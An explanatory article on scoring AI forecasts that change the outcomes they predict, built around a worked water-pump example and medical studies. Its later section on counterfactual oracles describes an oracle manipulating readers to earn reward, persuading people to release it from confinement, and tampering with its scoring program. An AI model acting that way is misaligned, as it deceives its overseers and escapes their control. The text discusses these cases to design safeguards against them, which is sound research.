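# Checking the accuracy of AI forecasts when people act on them

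## How acting on a forecast spoils its score

Forecast verification, the comparison of forecasts with what later happened, developed in meteorology, where a forecast of rain has no effect on the rain. AI systems now forecast which patients will return to hospital, which pupils will fail to graduate and which machines will break down, so that people can try to prevent these events. A hospital telephones the patient or a school finds a tutor, and often the event does not happen. The outcome then partly reflects the response to the forecast, so comparing the forecast with the outcome can make the forecaster look more or less accurate than it is.

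Researchers call a forecast *performative* when its release changes the outcome it predicts. The word comes from the philosophy of language, where saying "I promise" performs the act of promising (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*). In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast with enough authority would set off activity that altered the result. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts this history and gives modern examples. A forecast can be self-fulfilling, as when a video service predicts that a visitor will like a clip and displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. It can also be self-defeating, as when a navigation service reports that a road is clear and the drivers it sends there fill the road.

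### Scoring a probability forecast

A probability forecast gives the chance of an event, such as 60%, instead of a yes or a no. A single outcome can hardly refute it, since a pump with a 60% chance of failing will survive 40% of the time. People therefore usually check such forecasts over many cases. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) defines a forecaster of yes-or-no outcomes as *calibrated* if the event occurs in a fraction *v* of the cases to which the forecaster gave probability *v*. For example, 60% of the pumps given a 60% chance of failing should fail.

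The Brier score grades each forecast separately and then averages. It is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. A forecast of 0.6 costs 0.16 if the pump fails and 0.36 if it survives. Lower is better. (The original version, which Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed for rain forecasts, also adds the squared gap for "no rain", so its values are twice as large.) If the event really has probability *q* and the forecaster gives *p*, the expected score is

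(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it vanishes when *p* equals *q*. A forecaster who wants a low score should therefore report what it believes. Brier wanted such a scheme, one that "should influence the forecaster in no undesirable way". But the argument treats *q* as fixed, which is true for rain but not for the failure of a pump, since engineers may repair the pump in response to the forecast.

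### Two outcomes for every pump

Statisticians describe the difficulty with *potential outcomes*. Each case has one potential outcome for each action that somebody might take. Imbens and Rubin (2015) give the example of a person with a headache, who has one potential outcome an hour after taking an aspirin and another after not taking it. Both are well defined beforehand, but at most one can occur. The statistician Paul Holland named this "the fundamental problem of causal inference" in 1986.

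A pump likewise has an outcome if the utility repairs it and a *no-action outcome* if the utility does not. Once the utility repairs a pump, no one can observe its no-action outcome, so any knowledge of it has to come from other pumps. That knowledge depends heavily on how the utility chose which pumps to repair. The *propensity* of an action is the probability that it was taken in a case, given what was known about that case.

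### A thousand pumps

Suppose a water utility runs 1,000 pumps, and an AI estimates each one's chance of failing within a year if nobody repairs it. The AI puts 200 pumps at 60% and the other 800 at 10%, and these probabilities are exactly right. Without repairs, 120 of the 200 and 80 of the 800 would fail on average. A repair cuts a 60% risk to 10%. The utility repairs 180 of the 200, chosen at random, and none of the 800. The propensity for repair is therefore 0.9 in the high-risk group and zero in the low-risk group. Assume too that repairing one pump does not affect the others.

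The 20 are *withheld cases*, and what the utility withheld was the repair; the engineers saw the forecast for every pump.

After a year, the expected number of failures is 18 among the 180 repaired pumps and 12 among the other 20, for a total of 30 in 200 pumps, or 15%. An auditor who compares the 60% forecast with the 15% failure rate will conclude that the forecast overstated the risk fourfold, even though all the AI's probabilities were correct.

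Suppose a rival forecaster gives the 200 pumps 15% and agrees with the AI about the 800. When the forecasts are scored against what happened, the AI's expected score on the 200 is (0.60 − 0.15)² + 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.330, while the rival's is 0.15 × 0.85, or about 0.128. Both score 0.090 on the 800. Over the whole fleet, the AI averages 0.138 and the rival about 0.098, so the rival does clearly better.

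The AI's 60% forecast was for pumps that nobody repairs, so the no-action outcome is the natural target for scoring it, though not the only defensible one. On no-action outcomes, 60% of the 200 pumps fail and the ranking reverses, with the AI averaging 0.120 and the rival 0.161. The rival's forecast matches what happened only because the utility acted on the AI's forecast instead. If the utility had relied on the rival, it would have had little reason to send out the crews, and about 120 of the 200 pumps would have failed instead of 30.

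Sometimes no forecast the AI could give would come true once people acted on it. Suppose the utility repairs nine-tenths of the group whenever the forecast exceeds 30%. Any forecast above 30% leads to repairs and a failure rate of 15%, and any forecast of 30% or less leads to no repairs and a failure rate of 60%, so every forecast is wrong. Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that some forecast will still come true after it is published if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. The utility's rule doesn't meet that condition, because the failure rate jumps when the forecast crosses 30%.

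Perdomo proves that randomised forecasts can overcome even this obstacle. In the pump case, a forecaster could give slightly above 30% to a random two-thirds of the 200 pumps and slightly below 30% to the rest. Failures would then average two-thirds of 15% plus one-third of 60%, which is 30%, and anyone who read both figures as "30%" would find the forecaster calibrated. But the forecasts would be nearly useless, because they would assign repairs at random. Perdomo shows more generally that a performative forecast can be perfectly calibrated and explain none of the variation in outcomes. Calibration is therefore a poor goal when the forecast helps to produce the events.

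Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, call the distortion in the naive pump score *outcome bias*. The action changes the outcome, and the score counts that change as the forecaster's error. They list infrastructure maintenance among the fields where this can arise, but the best-studied cases are in medicine. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the more often this treatment prevents low blood pressure, the more the model appears to overestimate risk.

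Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues (2017), in *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*, measured the effect in simulations, where the truth is known. They built a correct model of untreated risk and then tested it on 1,000 simulated people, half of whom received a treatment that halved the odds of the outcome. They repeated this 10,000 times. Observed events divided by forecast events should have come to 1.00. When riskier people were likelier to get the treatment, the ratio averaged 0.76, and when treatment was random it still averaged only 0.79. Randomising the action does not by itself remove outcome bias if the evaluator goes on to pool everybody. (For the pump fleet the same ratio is 110 failures to 200 forecast, or 0.55.)

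Acting on forecasts also distorts measures of ranking. The most common is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen case with the event had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case without it, counting ties as half. The AI's AUC is 0.75 on no-action outcomes but 0.54 on what happened, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The rival ranks the pumps in the same order, so it has the same AUC, and this measure cannot distinguish the two.

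Comparing scores can still lead an evaluator to choose the worse of two forecasters that rank cases differently. Chen and colleagues derived the condition under which this happens in data from a randomised trial, when the evaluator averages the AUC of the treated and untreated groups. That average favours a model that gives high ratings to cases the intervention helps little, because those cases go on to have the event even when treated. The evaluator chooses wrongly when the higher-scoring model's lead is smaller than the extra credit it gets for rating those cases highly.

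### Leaving out the repaired pumps

*The risks of risk assessment* (2024), a paper on medical prediction models, lists restricting the data by treatment status among its "causal blind spots", alongside ignoring treatment altogether. Discarding every pump that the utility repaired and scoring the forecasts on the other 820 would be a restriction of this kind, even though the no-action outcome is known for each of those 820 because nobody intervened.

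Of the 820 pumps left alone, 92 fail (11%), 12 of them high-risk and 80 low-risk. If nobody acted on any pump, 20% of the fleet would fail. The rate is lower among the pumps left alone because only one in 41 of them is high-risk, compared with a fifth of the fleet. This is *selection bias*, meaning that the cases left alone are not typical.

| Forecast for the 200 high-risk pumps | Score on what happened, all 1,000 | Score on no-action outcomes, all 1,000 | Score on the 820 left alone |
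|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (accurate) | 0.138 | 0.120 | 0.094 |
| 15% (rival) | 0.098 | 0.161 | 0.099 |

*Expected Brier scores; lower is better.*

On the 820 remaining pumps, the accurate forecaster scores better by only 0.005, instead of 0.04. The whole difference comes from 20 pumps, and a little bad luck in a real year would hide it. Both forecasters also look better than they are, because most of the remaining pumps are easy to forecast.

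Even the correct ranking of the two forecasters depends on the random draw. Suppose the engineers had instead chosen which 20 pumps to spare, and picked the soundest-looking ones, whose real risk was 20%. The AI's 60% could still be right as an average for the group of 200, but only 4 of the 20 would fail, and the rival would win on the 820 pumps, with a score of 0.092 to the AI's 0.096. With a random draw, the 20 resemble the other 180, so an evaluator can count each of them as ten pumps, which is the idea behind reweighting.

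Pajouheshnia and colleagues found the same pattern when they dropped treated people from their simulations. When treatment was random, calibration and AUC were both correct, though the sample was smaller. When nearly everyone above a risk threshold was treated, the AUC fell to 0.60 against a true value of 0.67. The worst result came when treatment was closely associated with a strong risk factor that the evaluator could not observe. The ratio of observed to forecast events then fell to 0.39, when it should have been 1.00. Ignoring treatment would have given 0.76, so the attempted correction made the error larger.

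### Forecasts that come true because people believed them

Acting on a forecast can also help it come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case from cancer care. A medical centre has been giving palliative radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and wants to treat fewer because of the side effects. It builds a model of six-month survival from its old records and decides to treat only patients with a good forecast. Patients with fast-growing tumours get poor forecasts, because these tumours shorten life, and so they lose the therapy. But fast-growing tumours are also the ones that respond to radiotherapy, so the centre now treats only the patients who don't benefit.

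In an invented example, half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 70% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it. The model was trained on data from when everyone was treated, so it forecasts 70% and 40%. After the centre adopts the model, survival among patients with fast-growing tumours falls to 20%, yet the AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 and the average Brier score improves from 0.225 to 0.205. The scores improve because the deaths caused by the policy widen the gap in survival between the groups, which makes outcomes easier to forecast.

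van Amsterdam and colleagues ran numerical experiments of their own and found harmful policies with AUC gains above 0.1, without extreme treatment effects. They also describe the reverse, a "beneficial self-defeating" model whose AUC falls because it helped people. The pump programme is a case of it. Within their setting, whether a rise in AUC signals harm or benefit depends on two further facts: whether the old policy was to treat everyone or no one, and whether the event is one that people want. A rise means harm in two of the four combinations and benefit in the other two. The AUC alone is no guide.

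Retraining a model on outcomes that its forecasts influenced can reinforce its errors. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that gives a 9% chance of survival to a patient with severe lung failure and a past stem-cell transplant. The hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance, so the patient doesn't receive it and dies. Engineers later retrain the model on records full of such deaths, and the forecast for similar patients drops to 0%.

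Some of those patients might have died even on the machine. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. The second kind causes no additional deaths, but it still stops people from learning, because avoidable and unavoidable deaths look the same in the records when nobody attempts treatment.

In these cases, a calibration check is more likely than AUC to reveal that something has changed. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40% survival and only 20% survive, so the check would flag the gap. It would also flag the pump forecasts, which prevented failures. The check shows that outcomes differ from the forecast, but not whether the forecast helped, did harm or was simply wrong. Good calibration is not reassuring either, because it can mean that the forecast had no effect on outcomes. van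 Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated on the old records and stays calibrated once people use it, then either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only where treatment makes no difference. Their proof covers a simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and an old policy that treated everyone alike.

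## Which world the forecast is judged against

The 60% forecast for the high-risk pumps was right for a world without repairs, but repairs made it wrong for the year that followed. Anyone checking a forecast therefore has to decide first which world to compare it with.

A kidney patient's estimated risk of death can differ widely between these worlds. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) analysed the records of 2,045 Dutch patients who had started dialysis, 749 of whom later received a transplant. For a 50-year-old on haemodialysis, it estimated the risk of dying within ten years at 59–62% if nobody received transplants, with the exact figure depending on which of four methods was used. With transplants as available as in the study period, the risk was about 43%, and the risk of dying before getting a transplant was about 34%. Each is a reasonable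 measure of the patient's prognosis, but a model that predicts one accurately will look badly wrong if it is judged against another.

### Four possible targets

Suppose that without the AI's forecasts, engineers would rely on their own inspections and repair 80 of the 200 high-risk pumps, chosen in effect at random. With the forecasts, they repair 180, as before. A forecast for these pumps could then reasonably have any of four targets.

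| Target | Failure rate, high-risk pumps | Decision it serves | Data that test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-answer world | 40% | Whether the AI is worth having | Pumps whose forecast a random draw hid from the engineers |
| No-action outcome | 60% | Which pumps most need attention | Pumps that a random draw left unrepaired |
| Conditional forecast | 60% if unrepaired, 10% if repaired | Which action to take | Pumps given each action at random |
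| World after reading | 15% | How many failures to budget for | All pumps, as they turned out |

In the *no-answer world*, nobody sees the forecast, but the engineers still repair 80 pumps. Eight of those fail, as do 72 of the other 120, so 80 of the 200 pumps fail, or 40%. When the engineers see the forecasts, 15% fail, and the difference between the two rates measures the AI's value. The no-action outcome shows how badly a pump needs attention. A *conditional forecast*, which gives one forecast for each possible action, also shows how much a repair would help. Without that information, the engineers could waste a crew on a pump that has a 70% chance of failing with or without a repair.

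The world after people read the forecast is the only one of the four that the utility can check with its ordinary records. But a forecast's success there proves little, because Perdomo showed that a forecast can be calibrated in that world and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

Forecasts for the no-answer world and the world after reading also depend on how people currently make decisions. A second utility with identical pumps but more frequent inspections would have a no-answer failure rate below 40%, but its no-action rate would still be 60%. Van Geloven and colleagues make the same point about medicine. They compare four ways of handling treatment in a forecast and argue that only a forecast of the risk without treatment can inform the decision to treat, because the others become inaccurate as soon as doctors change how they treat patients.

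Researchers often don't say which world their forecast describes. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 16 models that forecast death among dialysis patients. For five models, researchers stopped following patients at transplant, which implicitly made the forecast apply to a world without transplants, but they didn't explain this. For three, they counted deaths after a transplant, and for another three they excluded transplanted patients altogether. For the remaining five, they didn't report how they had dealt with transplants, so nobody can tell what those risk figures mean.

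### Hiding an answer does not prevent an action

People may still act when they don't see a forecast, so the no-answer world differs from the no-action outcome, although the two are easy to confuse. Suppose the utility hides the forecasts for 50 of the 200 high-risk pumps, drawn at random, and the engineers repair 20 of the 50 on their own judgement. On average, two of the repaired pumps and 18 of the 30 unrepaired pumps fail, which is 40% of the 50. This is a fair test of a 40% forecast for the no-answer world. If it were used to test the 60% no-action forecast, an accurate forecaster would appear to overstate the risk by half.

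Excluding the 20 repaired pumps would bring back selection bias if the engineers had chosen to repair the ones that rattle. To test the 60% forecast, the utility has to withhold repairs at random, whether or not the engineers can see the forecasts. Withholding repairs would not show what the engineers would have done without the forecasts.

The same confusion arises with medical records. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Treatment Drop-in*, point out that offering treatment to high-risk patients assumes that the forecast gives their risk without treatment. But in the records researchers use to build the models, some patients start treatment between the forecast and the outcome, which Sperrin and colleagues call *treatment drop-in*. Van Geloven and colleagues discuss the example of QRISK3, which forecasts heart attacks and strokes over ten years. Its developers chose people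 who were not taking statins at the start, but ignored whether they began taking them later. A doctor who reads the result as the risk without statins will underestimate that risk and may prescribe statins to too few patients.

### The case from public administration

Public offices use forecasts to decide who gets job training, a hospital bed or a visit from an investigator. In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, Zezulka and Genin argue that these offices need forecasts of what would happen under each available action. Their main complaint about ordinary risk scores is that people misread them. A score that puts a worker at high risk of long-term unemployment describes the risk if the office proceeds as usual. A caseworker who reads it as the risk without intervention may offer the worker a training place, while one who reads it as the risk whatever the office does may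 give the place to somebody else, making the forecast more likely to come true.

Zezulka and Genin's second example is a model of death from pneumonia, in which a history of asthma lowered the forecast risk because hospitals had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. Doctors who relied on the forecast and sent these patients home would have put them in danger. Forecasting what would happen after doctors read the forecast would not have helped much either. A forecast of high risk would lead to intensive care and good outcomes, and a forecast of low risk would lead to home treatment and bad outcomes, so neither would come true. Zezulka and Genin suggest that only a middling forecast could come true, by leaving doctors unsure enough to produce middling results.

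Separate forecasts for each action can also settle disputes that a single risk score cannot. In earlier work with Swiss records, the same two researchers found that the workers at highest risk were less likely to get the most effective training, although they stood to benefit most from it. Giving them priority would narrow the gap between men's and women's chances of finding work without raising overall long-term unemployment. Officials could therefore support the same policy whether they wanted to help the neediest or get the best return on public money. Zezulka and Genin accept that separate forecasts are harder to produce than ordinary ones, and that ordinary ones are enough for decisions such as whether to carry an umbrella.

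Their argument assumes that releasing the forecasts changes which action people choose but not what each action leads to. This assumption could fail if doctors grew complacent about a patient with a good forecast, or if a patient overheard a bad forecast and responded less well to treatment. Zezulka and Genin think such effects will usually be small where the people who choose a treatment do not deliver it, and where forecasts stay private or staff communicate them carefully. At the water utility, the first condition is not met if the engineers who read the forecasts also do the repairs.

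### When a correct forecast exists

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, turn this assumption into a theorem. They begin by defining a correct performative forecast. A forecast *F* of an outcome *Y* is correct if

*F* = P(*Y* | do(*F*)),

where do(*F*) means that somebody releases *F* and its effects follow. In other words, the forecast has to match the probabilities that result from releasing it.

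Sometimes no forecast can meet this definition. In their stylised example, policy makers impose social distancing only if the forecast probability of a wave of Covid-19 cases is above one half. Distancing always prevents a wave, and without it a wave always comes. A forecast above one half therefore makes the true probability 0, and any other forecast makes it 1, so no forecast can match the true probability.

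A conditional forecast does work. It gives a probability of 1 without distancing and 0 with it. The policy makers choose distancing, few cases follow, and both parts of the forecast are correct. In the pump example, no single figure could come true because the utility repaired nine-tenths of the group whenever the forecast was above 30%. But a forecast of "60% if unrepaired and 10% if repaired" is correct however many pumps the utility repairs.

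Boeken and colleagues call the target *forecast-invariant* when the probability of the outcome, given the action, does not depend on the forecast. A causal diagram shows which variables can affect which. They show that if this diagram is all anyone knows about a system, forecast-invariance and the existence of a correct conditional forecast are guaranteed if and only if conditioning on the action blocks every path from the forecast to the outcome. If a path stays open, a correct forecast may still exist in a particular system, but the diagram cannot guarantee it.

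A path can stay open at the water utility in two ways. First, engineers who read "60% if unrepaired" might run the pump more gently while it waits for a crew, which lowers its risk without a repair. Counting a lighter load as an action and forecasting its result separately would fix this. Second, something such as the rattle can influence both the repair and the outcome. Suppose engineers repair only the pumps that rattle when forecasts are low, but nearly all pumps when forecasts are high. The repaired pumps are then in worse condition after low forecasts than after high ones, so their failure rate depends on the forecast even if the forecast affects only the choice of repairs. Recording the rattle and conditioning on it as well would block this path, and so would assigning repairs at random.

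A conditional forecast can be right about some actions and wrong about others, and records may never reveal the mistake. Boeken and colleagues therefore split correctness in two. A forecast is *observationally correct* if it is right about every action that has some chance of occurring once the forecast is out, and *counterfactually correct* if it is right about the actions that have none. In the distancing example, policy makers who receive the conditional forecast always choose distancing. The claim that cases would otherwise surge is counterfactual, and no later count of cases can contradict it. (This gives a forecaster who wants a good score some room to steer the decision.)

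Only observational correctness can be tested with data from the world in which the forecast was released. Statisticians use *positivity* to mean that every action has some chance of being taken in every kind of case. The utility repairs 180 of the 200 high-risk pumps and leaves 20 unrepaired, so it can check both parts of the forecast. It repairs none of the 800 low-risk pumps, so a forecast of how they would fare after a repair is counterfactual. If it repaired all 200 high-risk pumps, the 60% forecast for unrepaired pumps would become counterfactual too.

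### Forecasts for a world that no reader lives in

Some safety researchers want to ask an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, how likely an event would be if its answer had no effect, so that the oracle gains nothing by influencing events. The counterfactual oracle, which earns a score only when its answer stays hidden, is one such design. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) objects to these no-answer forecasts because whoever asks the question is going to read the answer. If the outcome depends on what the reader then believes, the forecast describes a world where the answer had no effect instead of the one the reader is in.

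He would rather ask what will happen after people read the answer, but that question can have several correct answers. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will see the answer. Announcing 10% would discourage everyone enough to make 10% correct. Announcing 90% would make 90% correct, and announcing 80% would make 80% correct, though that outcome would be unstable. An oracle that picks one of the three influences the founder's future, and her question gives it no basis for the choice.

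Heitzig's solution is for the oracle to report a set of probabilities. Readers might act on only part of the set, so he considers every subset, including the empty one, which stands for no answer. Each subset, if announced, would lead to some probability of success. The reported set must contain exactly these probabilities, and the oracle gives the smallest set that does. Heitzig proves that such a set always exists, even when no single probability would be accurate once announced. The rule determines in advance which set the oracle must report.

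The result is simpler if the answer has to be an interval. Suppose that the outcome's probability changes smoothly with the announced number and never falls when that number rises, and that people react to a range no more extremely than to the numbers inside it. Under these assumptions, the interval runs from the probability with no answer to the self-fulfilling probability that repeated questioning would reach from there. If the startup has a 40% chance with no answer, announcing 40% lowers the chance to 31%, announcing 31% lowers it to 23%, and so on down to 10%, so the oracle reports 10–40%.

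For the high-risk pumps, the same rule is less helpful. Suppose the engineers repair nine-tenths of the group if the top of the interval is above 30%, and nothing otherwise. The failure rate is 40% with no answer, 15% after a high answer and 60% after a low one, and the smallest self-consistent interval is 15–60%. Engineers deciding where to send a crew would learn more from being told that the failure rate is 60% for a pump they leave and 10% for one they repair.

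This is also the best reply to Heitzig's objection. The condition "if nobody reads this" is false for every reader, but a reader told what will happen "if you do not repair it" can still choose whether to make the repair. Even if the engineers repair the pump and the forecast's condition never comes about, the forecast can still have informed them well. The objection therefore counts against using a no-answer forecast to predict what will happen, but not against forecasting the no-action outcome. The objection is stronger in the startup case, where the forecast affects the outcome through confidence and effort and there is no short list of actions to condition on.

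Besides imagining that the answer disappears, the proposals that Heitzig criticises include asking how likely the event would be if the system gave the answer *q*, for different values of *q* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026, *The Scientist AI*). For the high-risk pumps, the correct reply is 60% for any *q* up to 30% and 15% for any *q* above 30%. This amounts to a conditional forecast in which the action is the announcement itself, and it is correct even though no announced probability would match the actual one.

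Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, require a released forecast to equal the system's own estimate of the outcome given that release. If several numbers qualify, software outside the predictor chooses among them using explicit criteria that people can audit. Heitzig offers his rule as one possible criterion. If no number qualifies, the software can release the one that comes closest to qualifying, which for the pumps would be a figure just above 30%, still 15 points too high. It can also withhold the prediction, for instance when the predicted risk of harm from answering is too great.

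A set-valued answer is harder to check than a single number. The utility could announce 15–60% for many pumps and see whether their failure rate falls inside the interval. Here the rate would be 15%, the interval's lower end. But an interval of 0–100% would always pass, so the check would also have to reward narrow intervals. That is hard to do with a *proper scoring rule*, a score that is best on average when forecasters report what they believe.

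Heitzig avoids the difficulty by scoring an earlier step. His oracle contains a predictor that gives an ordinary probability of the outcome under each possible announcement. An evaluator can score the probability for the announcement actually made against what happened. The probabilities for the other announcements remain untested, which Heitzig lists among his open questions. The utility could test more of them by randomly varying what it shows the engineers, but some of those announcements would then be misleading.

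### What to put in writing before release

A forecaster who gave the high-risk pumps 40% could later defend the figure as a forecast for the no-answer world, whatever it originally meant. To prevent this, the forecaster and the utility need to agree on four things in writing before anyone sees the forecast.

The first is the target. Van Geloven and colleagues would add the population and time the forecast applies to, such as all pumps in service on 1 January.

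The choice of target matters less when the forecast horizon is short. Over three days, before a crew could reach most pumps, all four targets would be nearly the same. Boeken and colleagues note that some Covid-19 forecasters relied on this and kept to horizons too short for new health measures to have much effect. But a three-day forecast is little help in planning a year's repairs. The data may not cover a long horizon, however. If doctors treat every patient of a certain kind within a year, the records contain nothing about how such patients fare untreated after that.

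The agreement should also name the resolution source, the record used to decide what happened. A maintenance log might list a pump as failed because a crew replaced it just before it would have broken, which counts the replacement as a failure. Some medical studies deliberately count actions this way, for example by counting heart surgery together with the heart attacks it may have prevented. This can be sensible, but the forecast is then judged on whether either the event or the action happened, not on the event alone.

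Finally, the list of actions has to cover anything the engineers might do in response to the forecast, including running a pump more gently. It should also specify which routine work continues whether or not they act on the forecast, since "no action" rarely means nobody touches the pump. For the high-risk group, the full statement might be: "If routine lubrication continues and nobody repairs the pump or reduces its load, there is a 60% probability that the control-room log will show that a pump in service on 1 January stopped working by 31 December."

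## Withholding answers at random

To test a forecast of what would happen if no one saw it, the water utility needs cases where no one sees the forecast. It can create these by hiding the forecasts for some randomly chosen pumps. It can then score those forecasts on what happens to the pumps, whether or not it repairs them.

The steps must happen in a fixed order. First, the AI gives its forecast for a pump, and a computer records it in a log that neither the AI nor the engineers can alter. The computer then randomly decides whether to release the forecast. If it withholds the forecast, the engineers see only a note that none is available. At the end of the year, a program checks whether the pump failed and computes the Brier score, without anyone having read the withheld forecast.

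If the draw came before the forecast, the AI might detect the result and take care only over forecasts that will be scored. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Paul Christiano therefore puts the draw after the system has committed to its answer. He argues that as long as the system cannot predict the draw, there can be no noticeable difference between the cases chosen for scoring and the rest. He considers this overkill for most present uses but wants a method that would still work for very capable systems. His guarantee covers how the system behaves when it answers, but what happens to the pump afterwards can still differ because engineers read some forecasts and not others.

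### Why the sealed cases give a fair score

Let *s* be the score that a pump's forecast would get if it were sealed. All 200 high-risk pumps have such a score, but the utility observes it only for the pumps it seals. If it seals 50, each pump has a 50/200 chance of entering the average and counts for 1/50 if it does, so its expected contribution is

(50/200) × (1/50) × *s* = *s*/200.

The 200 contributions add up to the average of *s* over the whole group, which is the score the forecaster would get if every answer were withheld. The estimate from a single draw can be too high or too low, but these errors average to zero over all possible draws, so the estimate is *unbiased*.

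Suppose the utility records three forecasts for the group, 60%, 40% and 15%, and shows the engineers only the first. As before, 40% of the pumps fail when the engineers see nothing and 15% fail when they see the forecast.

| Forecast | Score on sealed pumps | Score on released pumps |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.280 | 0.330 |
| 40% | 0.240 | 0.190 |
| 15% | 0.303 | 0.128 |

*Expected Brier scores; lower is better.*

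The 40% forecast scores best on the sealed pumps, as it should, while the 15% forecast scores best on the released pumps. With 50 sealed pumps, the 40% forecast would score better than the 60% forecast about nine times in ten. Sealing more pumps would make the result more certain, but it would also withhold more forecasts from the engineers. If the utility sealed some kinds of pump more often than others, it would need to use a weighted average of the sealed pumps instead of a plain one.

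The calculation also assumes that a pump whose forecast is sealed does as well as it would if every forecast were sealed. Choosing at random which forecasts to seal does not guarantee this, and several of the method's failures occur when the assumption is false.

### The counterfactual oracle

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) uses the same kind of draw to stop an oracle from influencing people through its answers. The paper assumes a worst case in which the oracle maximises its reward and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it from confinement. Even an oracle that does not try to escape may earn more reward by influencing events. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a trusted oracle that predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week. The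 prediction bankrupts the company, and the oracle earns full reward for accuracy.

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, the *counterfactual oracle*, a random *erasure event* occurs with a small probability each time the oracle answers. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives zero reward and the operators shut it down before they read the answer. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The reward is

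*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *F* is the quantity in question, *o* is the answer, and *I* is 1 if the erasure event *E* happens and 0 if it does not. *S* is a proper scoring rule, written here so that higher is better. One example is −(*F* − *o*)², the squared gap with its sign reversed.

Because the reward is zero without an erasure, the expected reward is

𝔼[*R*] = P(*E*) × 𝔼[*S*(*F*, *o*) | *E*].

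The answer has no effect on P(*E*), so the oracle does best by maximising the second factor. For the squared gap, this factor equals

−(𝔼[*F* | *E*] − *o*)² − Var(*F* | *E*).

Nobody reads the answer when an erasure happens, so neither the mean nor the variance of *F* depends on *o*. The best answer is then *o* = 𝔼[*F* | *E*], the expected value of *F* given that nobody reads the answer. The oracle would gain nothing by tricking its readers, because it has already received a reward of zero by the time anybody reads the answer. Everitt and colleagues show the same thing in a diagram with two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they do not. The reward depends only on the copy where nobody reads the answer, so the oracle has no incentive to change the other.

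Someone must still be able to score the erased answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors test the treatment when the answer is erased. Likewise, to train an oracle on the risk of leaving a pump unrepaired, the utility would have to skip the repair whenever the answer is erased.

Their experiment used 26 fictional companies, whose profits ranged from 0 to 25 without a published forecast. When the oracle published a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of this undisturbed figure plus 60% of the forecast. For example, if a company would have earned 6 and the oracle published a forecast of 6, the company earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The oracle was a small neural network that learned only from erased episodes. Its error on these fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts did not, because it had learned to predict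 profits without a published forecast. Once fully trained, it would underestimate profits in the published cases by 30% of the undisturbed figure.

Repeated training on the published cases would have removed that error, but only by pushing the forecast towards a self-fulfilling number. For the same company, that number is 10.5, since 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. The experiment illustrates the difference between the two targets, but the network is too small to show whether the design would restrain an oracle capable of manipulating people.

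Wei Dai, in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes the design in ordinary machine learning terms. The system learns from labelled examples and keeps learning after launch. The examples come from randomly chosen episodes, in which the oracle's output stays hidden until the label exists. "Erasure" means that an episode was chosen for training. Wei Dai thinks Armstrong and O'Rourke go too far in calling the design safe, partly because training might produce a system that pursues something other than a good score on the current question. A commenter on the post adds that the scoring program is itself a physical system, which a capable oracle might tamper with.

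*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes a version in which no answers are actually withheld. The oracle predicts what would happen if people saw a blank screen, using a model learned from a world in which they always see an answer. The records therefore contain no blank screens to learn from. Holtman suggests that a more sophisticated system could use past cases in which people received an answer to an unrelated question, which would have told them just as little. Holtman's version is weaker for checking accuracy, because its predictions about the blank screen can never be compared with real outcomes.

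### Two trials with hidden scores

Between September 2018 and December 2019, emergency services in Copenhagen hid some of a machine learning model's alerts from dispatchers at random. The model analysed emergency calls and raised an alert if it detected a possible cardiac arrest. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) describes the trial, which randomised 5,242 calls with a suspected cardiac arrest. Dispatchers saw the alert in 2,581 of them. In the other 2,661, the computer hid the alert but recorded when it would have appeared.

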